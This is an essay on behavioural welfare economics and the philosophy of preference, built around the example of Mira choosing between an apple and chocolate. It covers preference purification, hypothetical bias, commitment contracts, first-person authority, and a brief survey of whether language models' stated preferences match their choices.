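Infante and colleagues object more generally that purification treats a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell. In this picture, the inner agent has coherent preferences and reasons without error, and the shell is the source of poor information, miscalculation and failures to carry out decisions. Psychologists know a good deal about the shell, but nobody has explained how the inner agent reasons, because economists assume that it reasons correctly. Consistent choices also come from mental processes, and they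 need an explanation as much as inconsistent ones do.

A defender of the inner agent might identify it with what psychologists call System 2, our slow and reflective thinking, and the shell with System 1, which is fast and automatic. Infante and colleagues doubt that this works. System 2 evolved later and seems mainly to help with problems that System 1 can't handle, so there is no obvious reason to expect System 2 to rank every option by itself.

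Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden doubt that perfect reasoning would always produce a ranking. They imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but knows everything relevant, never miscalculates and has complete self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but there may be no formula that turns these facts into a verdict about which is better overall. If there isn't, and he feels inclined to take whatever is at the front, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it, even though his choices then depend on the display just as Joe's do.

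Similarly, perfect self-control would help Mira stick to a decision, but she might still have to decide how to weigh health against pleasure. SuperReasoner would have no such trouble ranking energy tariffs, because that takes only arithmetic and a wish to pay less.

If a perfectly rational being must be able to rank everything, SuperReasoner would have to fill the gaps in his ranking, arbitrarily if necessary. A preference he made up for this reason is hardly one that Joe had all along.

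Savage's response to the Allais gambles shows how a real person might fill such a gap. He was one of the founders of expected utility theory, yet when he first saw the gambles he chose 1 and 4, like many other people. He then set them out as numbered lottery tickets and saw that only the first 11 tickets mattered. He asked himself whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He wouldn't, so he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and said he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues point out that he had added a third choice to the two that conflicted, and used it to settle the conflict because he felt more confident about it. Someone who felt more confident about Gamble 4 could have kept that choice and switched from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2.

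### Regret as evidence

Hausman agrees that nobody has an inner rational agent, but he denies that purification needs one. He describes a person who generally cares about her health and appearance and deeply regrets her occasional sugar binges. He thinks these ordinary facts about her are enough to show that, without her flaws, she would prefer fruit to cake.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *'On the Econ within'*, reply by telling more of Joe's story. When Joe notices his waistline in the mirror, he regrets eating the cake. But he also values small pleasures and thinks life has room for spontaneity. If he had had too little money for the cake, he might have regretted having to eat fruit. His regrets, like his choices, depend on what he is paying attention to. If we ask him which moment shows his true self, his answer may also depend on when we ask.

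Psychologists can explain both of Joe's choices the same way. A prominent display draws his attention to some features of the food, and he gives those features more weight. Infante and colleagues argue that calling one distribution of attention correct and the other an error adds nothing to this explanation.

Their reply shows that regret isn't decisive, but it can still be good evidence. If Mira regrets the chocolate every time, even while eating it, and never regrets ordering an apple, even when the chocolate is in front of her, Ana's view looks much better than Ben's. If she instead regrets the chocolate afterwards and regrets the apple whenever she has to eat one, her regrets are as inconsistent as her choices. Hausman's example is convincing because it includes regrets on only one side.

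### Coherence without an inner agent

A defender of purification can also drop the assumption of an inner agent and appeal to standards of coherence. On this account, a person's purified preferences are those that result from the smallest change to all of her beliefs, wants and intentions that would remove the conflicts between them. These preferences need not have existed anywhere in her mind, so the account doesn't depend on any theory of how she reasons.

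Suppose Mira intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires her to take the apple, and knows that the choice is hers, but intends to take the chocolate. These attitudes conflict. If we replace her intention to take the chocolate with an intention to take the apple, the conflict disappears, and the purified Mira prefers the apple.

However, we could also remove the conflict with a different single change, dropping Mira's intention to stay healthy, which would leave her free to take the chocolate. A defender might reply that good health matters to many of her other plans, so dropping the intention would create new conflicts. Or he might break the tie by appealing to the common knowledge that health is usually good for people. This seems reasonable if purified preferences are only evidence of Mira's welfare, as Hausman thinks. But even if the apple is probably better for her, it doesn't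 follow that she preferred it.

Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, argues more generally against purification. She grants that a rational person would have precise, consistent preferences, but says this doesn't mean there is one precise set a person ought to have. Similarly, a law that everyone must drive on the same side of the road doesn't determine which side.

One of her examples is a choice between two flats at the same rent. The first is small and tasteful with a short commute, and the second is large and tacky but close to nature. You care about all of these things, but you may have no settled view of how much extra space makes up for a longer journey. So you choose the first flat after an annoying commute and the second after seeing pictures of the countryside. Neither choice goes against what you want. Constantly changing your mind could cost you money, so you have a reason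 to settle on one flat, but you could settle on either. Until you do, there may be no fact about which flat you truly prefer.

Thoma warns that analysts are likely to fill such gaps with their own values. In discussions of nudging, for example, writers tend to assume that consumers really prefer the healthier option. This could be why Ana's view of Mira sounds like common sense and Ben's sounds slightly perverse.

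### What preferences would have to answer to

Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, argues that "underlying" preferences can be understood in two ways and that both cause trouble. If they are actual states of mind, every inconsistent choice is a case of weakness of will, in which someone acts against her own better judgement. This is hard to believe of people who choose Allais's Gambles 1 and 4. If they are instead the preferences a person *would* have in better conditions, they may have little to do with what she wants now. For example, if you already knew everything, you might have no wish to read or learn, but that doesn't mean you have no interest in learning while you are ignorant.

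Thoma proposes judging preferences by a person's desires for particular features of the options, such as taste and health. A preference is mistaken if it serves those desires badly, for instance because the person misunderstood what was on offer. If Mira chose the chocolate because she thought the apple was made of wax, her choice would be a mistake. But when her desires don't determine how to trade taste against health, neither snack is better by her own standard. Thoma thinks this justifies Bernheim and Rangel in leaving such options unranked.

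Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2022) reach a more sweeping conclusion in *Preference Purification in Behavioural Welfare Economics*, and they call it an impossibility result in the subtitle. Purification relies on a value they call normative context-independence, which requires the same snack to be better for Mira in both settings. They see only a limited justification for this value when choices vary as hers do, and they conclude that it *might* be impossible to find a general strategy for inferring true preferences from incoherent choices. Purification may still be possible in particular cases, such as energy tariffs, where we have other grounds for saying what people want.

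### Preferences as evaluations

Ana and Ben's disagreement also depends on what a preference is. Hausman defines one as an evaluation in someone's mind. The evaluation needn't be careful or well informed, but the person must actually rank one option above the other.

Economists who use the word this way usually assume that people act on their preferences as far as their beliefs allow. If Mira does, she ranks the apple higher when she orders and the chocolate higher on the day. Both are real preferences, and the dispute is about whether something distorted one of them. If she doesn't always act on her evaluations, she may rank the apple higher throughout and take the chocolate anyway. She may also have never weighed health against pleasure and have no overall evaluation.

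On Hausman's view, Mira may or may not have a true preference. Her behaviour is evidence about her preference only if we make assumptions about her beliefs and how closely her choices follow her evaluations. Since an evaluation is a mental state, an observer might also learn about it from her mental processes.

### Preferences as patterns in choice

Thoma doubts that people usually have the mental evaluations Hausman describes, even when their choices are consistent. She thinks they would take too much mental processing and explain too little. In other work she defends a version of revealed preference, on which preferring one option to another just means that a person does or would choose it from a specified set.

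Her example is a woman who drinks coffee one morning because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she wants to stay calm for an important meeting. We would ordinarily say that she prefers coffee to tea, though that isn't true in every context. To describe her preferences in a way that holds in every context, a theorist has to treat coffee on a quiet day and coffee before a meeting as different options, and do the same for everything else that might matter to her. It is hard to believe that she has evaluated all of these alternatives, but there may still be a fact about which of them she would choose.

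Hausman replies that such finely described alternatives are an idealisation whichever account we accept. He also argues that if someone would choose toast whenever she believed it was available, this disposition is already a mental preference, because it depends on what she believes. This seems right about people, but it leaves open whether they must also have evaluated the alternatives.

If preferences are patterns in choice, Mira prefers the apple when she orders ahead and the chocolate on the day. An observer who knew everything she would choose would know all her preferences, and there would be no truer preference behind them. But to call either choice a mistake, the observer would need a standard other than her preferences. Thoma uses desires as that standard. An economist can therefore accept Thoma's account of preference and still ask which snack serves Mira's desires better, though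 neither may serve them better.

### Preferences as the best interpretation

The philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis approached the question through what each called radical interpretation, the problem of understanding a stranger without knowing at the start what she believes, what she wants or what her words mean. A person's actions depend on both her beliefs and her wants, so an interpreter can usually keep a mistaken view of one by changing his view of the other. If he thinks a woman carrying an umbrella wants to get wet, he can suppose that she believes umbrellas attract rain.

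One approach relies on the principle of charity, which is roughly that an interpreter should look for beliefs and wants that make a person mostly reasonable, given her circumstances. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), Lewis imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and want to know his mind. He argues that we should credit Karl with beliefs and desires that give him good reasons for what he does, and that it would make sense for someone with his history to have.

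The second requirement, charity, helps us choose between desires that behaviour can't distinguish. Lewis later gave the example of a strange desire for a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case for a life lasting an even number of weeks. If Karl was born on a Tuesday, he may act the same whether he has this desire or simply wants a long life. Under charity, we credit him with the ordinary desire.

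Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any wants fit Mira's behaviour if we can choose any planner to go with them. Charity also limits this choice. A charitable interpreter favours wants that he can see the point of and planners that usually satisfy them, so he rules out interpretations in which Mira wants nothing or always does the opposite of what she wants. Charity is a normative assumption, because the interpreter has to decide what counts as reasonable before he can apply it. Evans and colleagues made a similar assumption when they limited their algorithm to agents with familiar weaknesses.

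Davidson and Lewis held that a person has a preference if the best overall interpretation of her includes it. Charity therefore helps determine what she prefers, and isn't just a useful guess about a hidden fact. Davidson doubted that anything could clearly show that someone preferred A to B, B to C and C to A at the same time, because we can only make sense of a preference against a background of coherent attitudes. If he was right, some coherence is a condition of having preferences, so an observer doesn't need to discover it by experiment.

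But the principle of charity may not give us a reason to choose between Ana's and Ben's interpretations, because a woman who wants the apple and gives in to temptation is easy to understand, and so is one who wants the chocolate and tries to look sensible. Lewis thought that if two different interpretations ever met every requirement perfectly, we must have overlooked a requirement, but he expected that often no interpretation would be perfect and that several might strike different balances between the requirements. If that is true of Mira, she definitely prefers either snack to the bun but has no definite preference between the apple and the chocolate. Her behaviour would be only part of the evidence, since Lewis's interpreter may use every physical fact about her, including facts about her brain.

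Charity can also mislead. An interpreter who values health may think a reasonable person would want the apple, and so conclude that Mira does. The philosopher Richard Grandy (1973) proposed a "principle of humanity", under which we expect others to think as we would in their place, errors included. This makes temptation a natural explanation, since most of us have felt it. But an interpreter who has often eaten fruit to impress his colleagues may find it just as natural to explain Mira's choice that way.

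A more basic objection is that our interest in understanding people doesn't determine what is in their heads. If preferences are mental states that cause choices, a person could have a strange desire, and the most charitable interpretation of her would be false. Charity would then be a good rule for guessing what people want, because most people resemble their interpreters, but it would not make the guess true.

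### Preferences made when someone asks

People may not have a full set of preferences before anyone asks about them. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic argued that people often work out a preference only when they need one, using a method that depends on the question. This fits experiments in which people chose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the long shot. On Slovic's view, neither the choice nor the price has to reflect a value they already held.

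In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec tested how far an irrelevant number could change what people would pay for a product. They showed 55 business students at MIT six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay for it. The answers could lead to real purchases, so the students had a reason to take them seriously.

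The digits are practically random, but they greatly affected how much students offered. Students whose digits were in the highest fifth offered about $56 for the keyboard on average, while those in the lowest fifth offered about $16. For the chocolates, the averages were about $21 and $10. For every product, students with digits in the upper half offered at least 57% more than those in the lower half.

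Almost all the students still offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for the better of two wines. Ariely and colleagues concluded that people may have little idea what something is worth to them in dollars, but that once they have named one price, they choose others that fit with it. An observer who saw only one student's prices might therefore think they revealed stable values, even though different digits would have led the student to name different prices.

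Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) used a method similar to the MIT one and found that random numbers had very little influence on people's values for common products and none for lotteries. The MIT results show that an orderly set of answers can contain a large arbitrary element, but they don't show that random numbers have such large effects in general.

People may also construct preferences from more lasting attitudes. As Thoma notes, Bernheim accepts that people form overall preferences when they have to choose, but he thinks they do so by combining attitudes they already have towards the features of the options. Mira might always like sweetness and care about her health, but only combine the two when she orders at the canteen. She would then have no true preference between the apple and the chocolate apart from the ones she forms on each occasion. An observer could learn from her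 behaviour which preferences she forms and what influences them, and could also explain why she never takes the bun if her behaviour revealed enough about her lasting attitudes.

Mira knows both snacks well, which is a reason to doubt that she starts afresh each time. Few of the students had probably had much practice pricing cordless keyboards, but she has eaten apples and chocolate for years and still switches in the same direction every week. A defender of construction can answer that she meets the same influences every week, with an order form on Monday and the chocolate in front of her on Friday. The canteen could test this by putting a bar of chocolate next to the order form. If she then started ordering chocolate, we would know that seeing it affects her choice, but Ana could still say that it tempts her away from what she wants, and Ben could still say that it reminds her.

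## When people say one thing and choose another

Ana and Ben could ask Mira which snack she prefers. She has already told a colleague that it is the apple, which seems to favour Ana. Economists have traditionally distrusted such answers, because people have to live with what they choose but not with what they say. But a person's choice doesn't show how they rank the options they rejected. For this reason, Manski and Mullahy (2026), in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?*, put more hope in surveys than in records of past choices. A survey can offer people any choice, including one that nobody would face in real life, such as a choice between two illnesses.

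### Why words and choices diverge

Mira says "apple" but takes the chocolate on the day. She could do this for several reasons, which imply different things about what she wants.

She had nothing to lose by saying the first thing that came to mind. She may also have wanted to please her colleague. If he was eating an apple at the time, agreeing with him was the friendly thing to do. An observer could test this with an anonymous questionnaire, though some people might still give the sensible answer because they like to think of themselves as sensible.

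She may also have been thinking of different options, perhaps picturing a crisp apple when the canteen's are often floury. Manski and Mullahy recall Manski's 1999 warning that surveys usually leave out some of what people would know when they really had to choose. People then have to guess what they would do, and even those who guess sensibly may choose differently later. Manski suggested asking for probabilities instead. If Mira expects the canteen to have floury apples one week in five, she might say there is an 80% chance she will take the apple. If she then takes the chocolate every Friday, floury apples can't be the whole explanation. But her answer would only forecast what she will do, and she could forecast that she will take the chocolate while insisting that she prefers the apple.

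That would make sense if she gives in to temptation, as Ana believes. What she said would then be right, and her choice on the day would be the mistake. Finally, Mira may be telling her colleague what she wishes she preferred.

### Hypothetical and real payments

Researchers have measured the gap between words and choices most thoroughly for prices. They ask some people what they would pay for a product, and ask others the same question when their answer may commit them to buying it. In one common method, a person names the most she would pay, a price is drawn at random, and she must buy the product at that price if it is no higher than hers. The roulette wheel that Lichtenstein and Slovic used worked the same way, except that people were selling bets.

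People name higher prices when they don't have to pay, and economists call the difference hypothetical bias. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, combined 77 studies that measured both hypothetical and real prices for the same product, and found that the hypothetical ones were 21% higher on average. The gap was larger for more expensive products, perhaps because people can ignore their budgets when the money is imaginary.

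Other surveys have produced much larger gaps. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which draws on 462 observations from 87 studies, reports that people overstated what they would pay by a factor of two. It covers contingent valuation, a survey method that economists often use for public goods that aren't sold in shops, such as nature reserves. People have little practice paying for such goods, which may explain part of the difference, though the two analyses also used different statistical models.

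Even a 21% gap between what someone says he would pay and what he would really pay can make his choices contradict his words. Suppose a man says he would pay $5.50 for an umbrella but would really pay only $4.55. His answer implies that he would rather have the umbrella than $5, but when a shop offers it to him for $5, he keeps his money. His answers are still informative. If he overstates every price by the same proportion, they rank products correctly, and an observer who knows the proportion can correct the prices. But the average gap is a poor guide to any one person, because the gap varies with the product and the method.

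Marketing researchers often estimate what people would pay for a product by having them choose between imaginary products with different features and prices. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that this was less accurate than asking them directly, with a bias about 10 percentage points higher. Many had expected the opposite, because the choices resemble shopping. So making a question look like a choice doesn't seem to help much if nothing depends on the answer.

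Schmidt and Bijmolt treat the real price as the person's actual valuation. This is sensible for a company that wants to know what it can charge, but anyone using it to learn what people prefer would be assuming from the start that when choices and words conflict, the choices are right. The MIT students who bid for keyboards and chocolates also knew that they might have to pay, and the last digits of their social security numbers still affected their bids. Real payments give people a reason to take a question seriously, but don't guarantee that they have a settled answer.

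### Paying to be held to one's word

Sometimes people stake money on doing what they say they will do. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) tested a contract that a bank in the Philippines offered to smokers. A smoker who signed deposited at least 50 pesos, about $1, and could add to the deposit but not withdraw anything for six months. She then took a urine test for nicotine. If she passed, she got her money back without interest, and if she failed, the bank gave it to charity.

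Someone who is happy to smoke has no reason to sign a contract to stop smoking, and neither does someone who wants to stop and is sure that she will. The contract should appeal mainly to people who want to stop but expect to be tempted. The theory of rational addiction treats smoking as a consistent plan, which implies that nobody should want the contract.

The bank offered the contract to 781 smokers, and 83 of them (11%) signed. About 72% of the 781 had told the bank's staff that they wanted to stop smoking at some point in their lives, and about 18% that they wanted to stop now. Those who signed were more likely to have said they wanted to stop now (29%, compared with 16% of those who didn't sign). But these figures imply that only about one in six of the people who said they wanted to stop now signed the contract.

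The others may still have meant what they said. Some may have expected to stop without help, distrusted the bank, or been unable to spare the money. When a bank employee would come to collect the deposits, 12% signed, but when smokers had to take them to a branch, only 4% did. The difference probably had more to do with the trip than with how much people wanted to stop.

The people who signed committed 550 pesos on average, about a fifth of a month's income. Even so, 66% of them failed to stop smoking. Giné and colleagues suggest that the signers may have overestimated their self-control. Or they may have known the risk and signed to give a serious attempt a better chance. The offer did help some people. A year after the bank first approached the smokers, it gave them a surprise test with no deposits at stake. Those who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely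 to pass than those who hadn't, depending on what the researchers assumed about people who were not tested.

The contract makes it hard to dismiss a signer's wish to stop as idle talk, but it doesn't show that her later cigarettes were mistakes. Like Mira, she chose one thing in advance, by signing, and another on the day, by smoking. Ana would say that the signer wanted to stop and gave in. Ben could say that the signer hadn't realised how much she would miss smoking. If Mira paid the canteen a deposit that she would lose by taking the chocolate, we could rule out that she said "apple" only to please her colleague, but Ana and Ben could still disagree about her choices in much the same way.

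### Wishing for different preferences

Mira might also be sincere when she says "apple" and still prefer the chocolate. In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished desires for things from desires about one's own desires. His best-known example is an addict who hates his addiction. The addict wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants to act on the second desire. Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, made a similar point about preferences in 1974. A smoker may prefer smoking to not smoking, yet prefer to have the opposite preference.

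There is nothing inconsistent about this, because the two preferences rank different things. If it is true of Mira, then

u(eating the chocolate) > u(eating the apple)

and

u(being someone who prefers the apple) > u(being someone who prefers the chocolate).

A single utility function can satisfy both inequalities. Her colleague is misled only if he mistakes a statement about the second inequality for one about the first.

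The difference matters to anyone who wants to help Mira. If she wants the apple and gives in to temptation, her friends can help by hiding the chocolate. If she prefers the chocolate and merely wishes she didn't, hiding it leaves her with a snack she likes less, and she would rather have a pill that made her prefer apples. An observer could ask her whether she wants her friends to hide the chocolate, but a "yes" wouldn't settle the question, because even if she prefers chocolate, she might hope to acquire a taste for apples by eating more of them.

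Frankfurt thought that when a person wants a certain desire to move her to act, that desire is her own in a way that the competing one isn't. This would be a reason to favour the apple even if the chocolate tempts Mira more. But a desire about desires can come from an advertisement or a nagging parent as easily as any other desire. People can also want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving to understand them, but doesn't want to take the drug. So even if Mira says she wishes she preferred apples, she may not want one for her snack.

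### Which to believe

An observer who always lets choices override words won't be misled by idle talk or flattery, and he can conclude that a man who praises documentaries but only ever watches football prefers football. He still can't tell what Mira prefers, because her choices conflict even when he ignores what she told her colleague. She ordered an apple a week ahead, then took a chocolate on the day.

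If words override choices instead, Mira prefers the apple. But her colleague asked her only once. If he asks again on Friday while she is unwrapping the chocolate, she may well say "chocolate", and then her statements conflict in the same way as her choices. The observer would have to decide which statement to believe, and the rule includes no way to do that.

A more promising idea is to treat both words and choices as imperfect evidence, and to put them into one model with a separate error rate for each. Suppose the observer starts out undecided between the two snacks. He thinks that what Mira takes on the day matches what she wants with probability c, that what she says matches it with probability r, and that the two kinds of error are independent. After she says "apple" and takes the chocolate, the odds that she wants the apple are

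(1 − c)/c × r/(1 − r).

If c is 0.7 and r is 0.9, the odds are about 3.9 to 1, so he should be 79% sure that she wants the apple. If r is only 0.6, he should be 39% sure. In general, the apple is more likely whenever r is greater than c, so he should believe whichever source he already considered more reliable.

The observer can also count the apple that Mira ordered a week ahead. If advance orders are as reliable as choices on the day, the two choices cancel out, and the odds in favour of the apple become r/(1 − r). The apple then wins as long as Mira's words are more reliable than a coin toss. This result supports Ana, but Ben would not accept that the two choices are equally reliable, since he thinks the advance order is the mistake. He could also deny that the errors are independent. If Mira orders the apple to look sensible and says "apple" for the same reason, her answer adds nothing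 to what the observer knew from the order.

Independence also affects how much weight repeated choices carry. With c at 0.7 and r at 0.9, one statement outweighs one Friday's choice. If she takes the chocolate on three Fridays and the errors are independent, the probability that she wants the apple drops to 41%. But if the same temptation affects her choice every week, he learns little from the second and third Fridays that he didn't learn from the first.

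One might hope to estimate the error rates from the data. Suppose another customer says "apple" 90% of the time when people ask him, and takes the chocolate on 80% of Fridays. Here are two explanations:

| | He wants the apple | He wants the chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| His words are right | 90% of the time | 10% of the time |
| His choices on the day are right | 20% of the time | 80% of the time |

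Both explanations predict exactly what the customer says and does, so asking him more often won't help. The observer can learn how often the customer's words and choices disagree, but not which of them is usually right. The observer may find it absurd that someone would be wrong about his own wants nine times out of ten, and he may be correct, but that is an assumption about how reliable people's reports are, which he didn't get from the customer's words or choices.

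The observer could try checking people's words in cases where the answer is clear. Mira says she prefers both the apple and the chocolate to the stale bun, and she never takes the bun, so her words seem reliable there. But she has no reason to lie about the bun and no trouble resisting it. To trust her equally about the chocolate, the observer has to assume that her reliability about the bun extends to the chocolate.

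Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies when Mira's answers are added to the records, because her answers are also behaviour and only enlarge the policy to be explained. They can rule out particular planners, such as one that makes her look sensible on order forms but blunt in conversation. However, each of the five readings of Mira has a version that also explains what she says. For example, in the reading where she wants nothing, her planner makes her say "apple" regardless.

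### What language models say and choose

Recent studies have found that language models' choices only sometimes match their stated preferences. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) reports robust correlations between the preferences that models stated and their choices in a virtual environment. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) had three models from 2025, one of them in two settings, make medical diagnoses and report how they weighed different errors. The reported weights matched 24 to 58% of the decisions. Weights that the researchers fitted to the decisions matched 61 to 82%, though fitted weights would be expected to match better. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found that seven models ranked outcomes consistently when asked to choose between them in pairs. The researchers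 then promised to bring about a particular outcome in return for the best work. Judges preferred work done for a high-ranked outcome to work done for a low-ranked one only 51.2% of the time, no better than chance, although urging the models to try hard did improve their work. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a choice. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared models' general principles with their decisions in concrete scenarios, but Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that such scenarios are hypothetical, and they required 20 models to carry out the tasks the models chose. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates preferences and decision errors together, and reports that the preferences models express in dedicated tests do not consistently account for how they play strategic games.

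### Whether only statements are inconsistent

Some people online argue that preferences are never inconsistent, only people's statements of them. They point out that no utility function can represent a cyclic preference, and conclude that such a preference makes no sense. On their view, someone who feels torn has reasons on both sides and hasn't finished weighing them. If she thought for long enough, she would discover what she had preferred all along.

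In many cases, it is plausible that a person's statement never accurately described their view. A man may say that it is never right to kill, then make an exception when someone mentions self-defence. He probably held the same view all along and hadn't thought of self-defence when he made the first statement.

But the argument about cycles shows only that a utility function can't represent inconsistent preferences. To conclude that nobody has such preferences, we would have to assume that a utility function can represent everyone's preferences, which is the point in dispute. Also, Mira's choices of the apple and the chocolate would conflict even if she had said nothing about them. A defender of the claim must therefore say that some choices don't express preferences either, and then needs a way to tell which ones do.

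The defender might reply that Mira's real preference is the one she would reach by thinking it over. But people can think hard and still disagree with expected utility theory. Savage changed his answer to the Allais gambles after reflection, but others stand by Gambles 1 and 4 after hearing the arguments. The defender can always say that they haven't thought for long enough, but unless he says how long is enough, no example could count against him.

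Thinking can also create a preference, as it might for someone choosing between Thoma's two flats. Mira could spend an hour weighing health against pleasure and decide that she prefers the apple. That may be true from then on, but it wouldn't follow that she preferred the apple last Friday.

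## What it means to be an authority on one's own preferences

If Ana and Ben can't agree about which snack Mira prefers, many people would tell them to take Mira's word for it, because she is the authority on what she wants. They might mean that she is more likely than anyone else to be right, that saying she prefers a snack helps to make it true, or that other people should go along with her answer even if it is wrong. Her inconsistency counts against some of these claims more than others.

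### Three kinds of authority

A person has epistemic authority about her preferences if she is better placed than others to know what they are. She has constitutive authority if sincerely declaring a preference can, at least in part, make it hers. She has decision authority if she has a right to have others follow her judgment, even if it is wrong.

Mira could have any one of these without the other two. Suppose the canteen manager chooses one snack for the whole office, and Mira craves chocolate, which nobody else has noticed. Her authority here is only epistemic. She is better placed than anyone to know about the craving, but she can't get rid of it by declaring that she prefers apples, and the manager has no duty to serve what she craves.

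Now suppose the manager is also choosing a tea. A colleague asks Mira whether she would rather have mint or ginger, which she has never thought about, and she decides on mint. Her colleague heard her decide and can see that she means it, so he knows her preference as well as she does. The manager may still choose ginger. Mira has only constitutive authority here, meaning that her decision created her preference.

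Finally, suppose the canteen has to serve whatever people order. Mira orders an apple because she believes she prefers it. Her sister, who knows her well, can tell that she is fooling herself and that no declaration will change what she craves. Mira still has a right to her apple, so she has decision authority without the other two kinds.

### Reports as beliefs about oneself

There is a simple argument that epistemic authority comes in degrees, and that other people can have more of it than the person herself:

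1. When someone says what she prefers, she expresses a belief about herself.
2. Beliefs about oneself can be false.
3. Other people may have evidence about her that she lacks.
4. So someone else may be more likely than she is to be right about what she prefers.

A person's authority on her own preferences may vary with the subject. Mira may know better than her sister which snack she wants, but not whether she wants to change jobs.

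A person can have less authority than someone else and still have some. Suppose that on a certain type of yes-or-no question, Mira is right 80% of the time and her sister 90%, and that their errors are independent. An observer with no view of his own would be 90% sure of the sister's answer if he heard only hers, but only about 69% sure if he also heard Mira disagree.

In an online discussion in 2011, one writer gradually came to accept the first premise. He had proposed that people examine their preferences as they examine their beliefs, by listing possible criticisms and deciding which they can accept. A commenter objected that most criticisms of a preference appeal to some other preference. A warning that something will shorten your life, for instance, matters only if you care about living long. The writer replied that we can't start from people's true preferences, only from what they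 find by introspection, which might be wrong. The commenter answered that the writer was then talking about beliefs about preferences, and could treat them like any other beliefs.

The writer agreed that if someone says he will choose as though his utility had no upper limit, and the mathematics suggests that he can't, we may disbelieve him, as we would if he said he had an invisible dragon in his garage. The writer concluded that criticising preferences was now trivial in principle, because we only have to ask whether someone will behave as though he has them, and we can use Bayes' rule to answer.

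This last step goes too far, because we can't use Bayes' rule to choose between Ana's and Ben's explanations of Mira's behaviour without assumptions about how she errs. The more modest claim that a sincere report of a preference can be false seems right. The argument also shows only that others *may* know better, not how often they do. The first premise is the most disputed, because several philosophers think that an avowal is more than a report.

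### Why we presume that speakers are right

In *First Person Authority*, Davidson tries to explain why we presume that someone is right when she sincerely says what she believes or wants, but don't presume this when others speak about her. He accepts that people can be wrong about their own attitudes and that other people's evidence can show it.

Davidson doesn't think it is enough to explain people's authority about their own attitudes by pointing out that they usually speak about them without consulting evidence. Claims made without evidence are not usually more reliable than claims made with it. He also rejects a comparison with eyewitnesses. We stop trusting an eyewitness who turns out to be short-sighted or prejudiced, but Davidson thinks a person "never loses his special claim to be right about his own attitudes", even if others prove him wrong on a particular occasion.

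Davidson's own explanation is about language. To learn from Mira's words what she prefers, her colleague has to interpret them. Even if they both know that she accepts the sentence "I prefer the apple", he might think she means only that apples are healthier. Davidson points out that interpreting her would be a difficult inference if he had to spell it out, and that Mira doesn't depend on any such inference to know what she means. She can still be wrong about what her words mean, since that depends partly on the clues she has given her listeners.

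Critics have objected that this explains only the part of a speaker's authority that comes from people using words differently. Ana and Ben understand Mira's sentence but disagree about whether it is true. Davidson's explanation gives Mira an advantage over a listener who might misunderstand her, but not much of one over her friends. It also doesn't refute the first premise, because on his account an avowal still expresses a belief that could be false.

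### Avowals as the default

Wright (1998), in *Self-knowledge*, compares statements about wants with statements about sensations. Someone who understands the words "I have a headache" and says them sincerely has a headache. Sincere statements about beliefs, hopes and wants can be false, because people can deceive themselves about them. Even so, we don't usually ask people how they know what they hope for, and we would find it odd if they had no idea what they hoped for.

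Sometimes people do work out what they want from evidence. Wright's example comes from Jane Austen's *Emma*. Emma learns that her friend Harriet loves Mr Knightley and has some hope that he loves her too. Emma is surprised by how much this upsets her, and realises that she wants Mr Knightley to marry nobody but herself. She has interpreted her own reaction, and a real person in her position could have got it wrong. But she didn't have to infer that the news upset her. Wright argues that people can interpret themselves only if they already know some of their attitudes without interpretation.

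Wright thinks people can't know these attitudes by observing them in their own minds. If wanting the apple were an event that Mira could observe in her mind on Monday, nothing she did later would affect whether it had happened. Yet we treat what she does on Friday as evidence about what she wanted on Monday.

Wright finds an alternative, which he calls the Default View, in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. What a person is willing to avow about her attitudes stands unless others can make better sense of her by overriding it. On this view, part of ascribing attitudes to someone is deferring to her about them unless there is good reason not to. This deference doesn't depend on her having observed some inner fact.

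The Default View limits how wrong a person can be about her own mind. If someone has poor colour vision, we can stop trusting anything she says about colours. But if we decided that she was sincere and nearly always wrong about what she believed, hoped and wanted, we could hardly still treat her as having beliefs and hopes. The customer who usually says "apple" and takes the chocolate could therefore be wrong nine times out of ten about which snack he wants, but the Default View makes it hard to accept that he is that unreliable about everything he says he wants.

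Wright himself has doubts about the view. He thinks that unless someone can explain why avowals have this special status, the view is little more than an invitation to stop asking why they have it.

### Making up one's mind

In *Authority and Estrangement*, the philosopher Richard Moran offers a reason to treat avowals differently from other reports. Someone who says "I don't know what I want" may have a desire that she can't identify. Or she may still be deciding, in which case she has no settled desire to discover and settles what she wants by forming one.

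People can often answer questions about themselves by thinking about something else. Moran takes an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans. If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you think about the state of the world, not yourself. Moran argues that this makes sense only if your belief is up to you, meaning that it depends on the reasons you find. The same can be true of desires. If Mira asks herself whether she wants a new job, she considers the pay and the hours. If she concludes that the job would be worse than her current one, she will normally stop wanting it.

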